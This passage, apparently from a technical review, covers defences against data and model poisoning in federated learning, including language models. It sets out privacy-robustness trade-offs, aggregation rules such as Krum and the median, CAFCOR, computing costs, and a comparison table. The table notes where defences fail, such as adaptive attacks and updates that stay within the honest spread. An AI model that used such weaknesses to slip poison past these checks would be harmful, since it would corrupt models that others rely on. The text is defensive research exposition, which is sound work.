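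The same review cites evidence that PATE, a private method in which many separately trained models vote, affects groups less unevenly than clipping and noise do at similar privacy levels. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) cites work in which private training even reduced disparities when combined with training designed to perform well on every group.

In federated learning, clients can keep personal models. Ditto, which Tian Li and colleagues published in 2021, trains a shared model and also gives each client its own, chosen to minimise

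loss on the client's own data + (λ/2) × squared distance from the shared model

In the earlier example, nine hospitals want a parameter to be 0 and the tenth wants 10. If a robust rule ignores the tenth hospital, it sets the shared value to 0. With a loss of (v − 10)²/2, the tenth hospital's personal value is then 10/(1 + λ), which is 5 for λ = 1 and about 9.1 for λ = 0.1. A small λ also protects a client if attackers corrupt the shared model, but the client learns less from others. Tian Li and colleagues report that their method was more accurate under attack than the robust methods they compared it with, and that its accuracy varied less across clients than that of the fairness methods.

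Ditto does not help a client whose own data is poisoned, or one with too little data to train on. A new hospital that downloads only the shared model also gets no benefit.

### Why privacy noise weakens robust aggregation

Clients that don't trust the server with their updates can add random noise before sending them, an approach called local differential privacy. The noise makes honest updates differ more from one another, so malicious ones are harder to recognise.

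Even if the noise is small in each parameter, it can dominate the update. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of a million parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. If clients clip their gradients to a length of 1, the noise is about ten times as long as the clipped gradient.

The proofs for rules such as Krum and the median require that the spread of honest gradients not be too large compared with the length of their average. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) shows that to meet this condition despite the noise added for differential privacy, either the batch size must grow with the square root of the number of parameters or the share of malicious clients must shrink. For ResNet-50, an image network with 25.6 million parameters, the paper gives a batch size of more than 5,000 per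 client.

They also trained a model with only 69 parameters to recognise phishing websites, using 11 clients, five of them malicious in the attacks. A batch size of 10 was enough without attacks or noise, and 50 was enough with either one. With both, training needed a batch size of 500.

Guerraoui and colleagues concluded that combining the two protections was impractical for large models. That conclusion was too strong, because a rule can be robust without meeting their condition, which is sufficient but not necessary.

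### The trade-off between privacy, robustness and accuracy

Two years later, much of the same team gave a more exact answer. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved that no method can provide full privacy, robustness and accuracy at once under these assumptions:

- The server follows the protocol but may try to learn about clients' data from what they send.
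- Fewer than half of the clients are malicious, and they can send anything.
- Communication with each honest client has to satisfy differential privacy.

Let n be the number of clients, f the number of malicious ones, m the number of samples per client, d the number of parameters, ε the privacy setting and G the difference between honest clients' data. Apart from constants and logarithms, the training error is at least

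d / (ε²nm²) + (f/n) × 1 / (ε²m²) + (f/n) × G²

The first term comes from privacy alone, the last from malicious clients alone, and the middle one is the extra error from protecting against both. This extra error arises because a method that works for every possible group of honest clients has to reflect each client's data fairly precisely, which a private method cannot do. Halving ε, which strengthens privacy, multiplies the first two terms by four. Doubling the data per client divides them by four but leaves the last term unchanged.

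The extra error (the middle term) can be tiny compared with the error from privacy (the first term). With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and a million parameters, the first term is 100,000 times the middle one. This requires a suitable combining rule, however. For the median and similar rules, the best known guarantee has a middle term d times as large, where d is the number of parameters. In this example, that would make it ten times the first term.

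Allouah and colleagues proved the lower bound for estimating an average under very strict privacy settings. They also gave a method whose error matches the bound, apart from a logarithmic factor, for strongly convex losses. For neural networks they have only an upper bound on the error, so the formula is not a reliable way to predict a real network's accuracy.

### When privacy protects against poison

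Differential privacy also limits how much a few samples can change the model, which seems to contradict the trade-off. Which effect applies depends on who adds the noise and what the attacker controls:

| Who adds the noise | What the attacker controls | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted server, after seeing the data or updates | A few samples or clients | Privacy and robustness can help each other |
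| Each client, before sending | Only the data, while the client's software still adds noise correctly | No extra conflict, in a result for simple one-off queries |
| Each client, before sending | The update itself | The trade-off applies |

A trusted server can add the privacy noise itself, which requires much less noise and does not hide the differences between clients. Without a trusted server, honest clients have to add the noise themselves, but malicious clients can skip it and send whatever they like. Secure aggregation also keeps individual updates private, but it prevents the server from inspecting them.

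*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) presents CAFCOR, a compromise between local noise and a trusted server. Every pair of clients shares a secret random seed and uses it to generate noise that hides each update but mostly cancels when the updates are averaged, as in secure aggregation. With n clients, f of them malicious, the privacy term in the error is proportional to (f + 1)/n², compared with 1/n for local noise and 1/n² for a trusted server. With 100 clients and five malicious ones, this is about 17 times smaller than with local noise and six times larger than with a trusted server.

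In tests with those numbers, CAFCOR was 83% accurate on handwritten digits and 72% on pictures of clothing, the same as training with a trusted server and no attackers. Training with local noise barely reached 30%. But the privacy settings were weak, with ε between 26 and 40. Under the formal guarantee at ε = 27.8, one client's data could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about a trillion. The clients also all had the same kind of data.

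The trade-off concerns how well a model fits the honest clients' training data. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) studies the other part of the error, which is the gap between performance on training data and on new data. When some clients are malicious and privacy is weak, adding noise widens this gap. Once the noise is strong enough that malicious clients can't reliably tell whether a particular record was used, more noise narrows it. The trade-off remains, because a model that has learned nothing performs equally badly on training data and new data and so has no gap.

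### What the computing costs

Sosnin and colleagues criticise voting methods because a developer has to train and run many models, but the total amount of training need not increase. In Deep Partition Aggregation, 250 models that each see 200 images process 50,000 images per pass, the same number as one model trained on the full set. Finite aggregation takes ten times as much training in the earlier example because it uses each sample in ten models.

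Running the models takes more computing, because every answer requires all 250. Certifying a language model against 250 poisoned documents requires at least 500 models, so each answer would take at least 500 times as much computing if every model were full-sized.

Private training can also be slow, because the computer has to clip each sample's gradient separately. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov needed 3.5 hours for one private pass through 60,000 nature photographs, while 30 ordinary passes took eight hours. Private training was therefore about 13 times slower per pass, and they could complete only one full run. Yang and colleagues later trained a smaller network in 16 minutes with private training and 15 without, so the slowdown depends greatly on the model and software.

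Larger collections take longer to filter. Li and colleagues found that TraceGuard's encoding and initial scoring time rose roughly in proportion to the number of pairs, up to about 600,000. LAION's collection has 5.85 billion pairs, almost 10,000 times as many. If 600,000 pairs took an hour and the trend continued, the whole collection would take more than a year on the same hardware, although many machines could share the work.

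As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and using one to read text takes two. A judge model that screens the data and is as large as the model being trained would therefore add about a third to the computing for one pass through the data. A perplexity filter with 1 billion parameters would add less than 3% to the computing for training a 13-billion-parameter model.

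Combining updates can also require a lot of computation. The rule Allouah and colleagues used for their 2023 result compares every possible group of honest clients, and there are about 17 trillion such groups when ten of 100 clients are malicious. CAFCOR's rule needs at most 20 rounds of calculation in the same case.

Cryptographic checks add work for every client. A typical commitment takes at least 32 bytes, compared with four for an ordinary number in an update, so committing separately to each of a million parameters increases the upload from 4 to 32 megabytes, not counting any proofs. Encrypted averaging is fairly efficient, but Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan note that medians and nearest-neighbour comparisons take much more computation under encryption. CAFCOR avoids this by having each pair of clients exchange seeds once before training. This takes little work for 100 clients, who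 form 4,950 pairs, but 10,000 clients form about 50 million.

### The defences compared

The accuracy costs in this table come from the experiments described in this and earlier sections, mostly with small models.

| Defence | What it needs to assume | Main costs | Attacks it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier filter | Most data are clean, and poison looks unusual by the chosen score | Lost clean data, possibly from rare groups; scoring the whole collection | Crude or familiar poison; often fails against adaptive attacks |
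| Clipping and noise | Few poisoned samples | From almost no accuracy to 22 percentage points; often more for rare groups | Targeted attacks with few samples |
| Dropping samples with isolated gradients | Effective poison has unusual gradients early in training | Up to 6 points of accuracy | Clean-label targeted attacks |
| Voting among separately trained models | The number of poisoned samples is below the certified limit | Much lower accuracy on hard tasks; many models to run | Any attack within the limit, which is often small |
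| Size limit on client updates | Few malicious clients, and a limit close to honest lengths | Less influence for clients with unusual data | Oversized updates; not sustained backdoors on rare inputs |
| Median, trimmed mean or Krum | An honest majority with similar data | Lower accuracy when clients' data differ | Extreme updates; not lies within the honest spread |
| Comparison with the server's own data | A clean dataset that resembles the clients' data | Collecting that data | Manipulated updates; weaker against backdoors |
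| Proofs about hidden updates | Harmful updates break the published rule | More computing and larger uploads for every client | The same as the rule, while updates stay private |
| Personal models for clients | Each client has enough clean data | Training and storing a model per client | Damage to the shared model; not poison in the client's own data |
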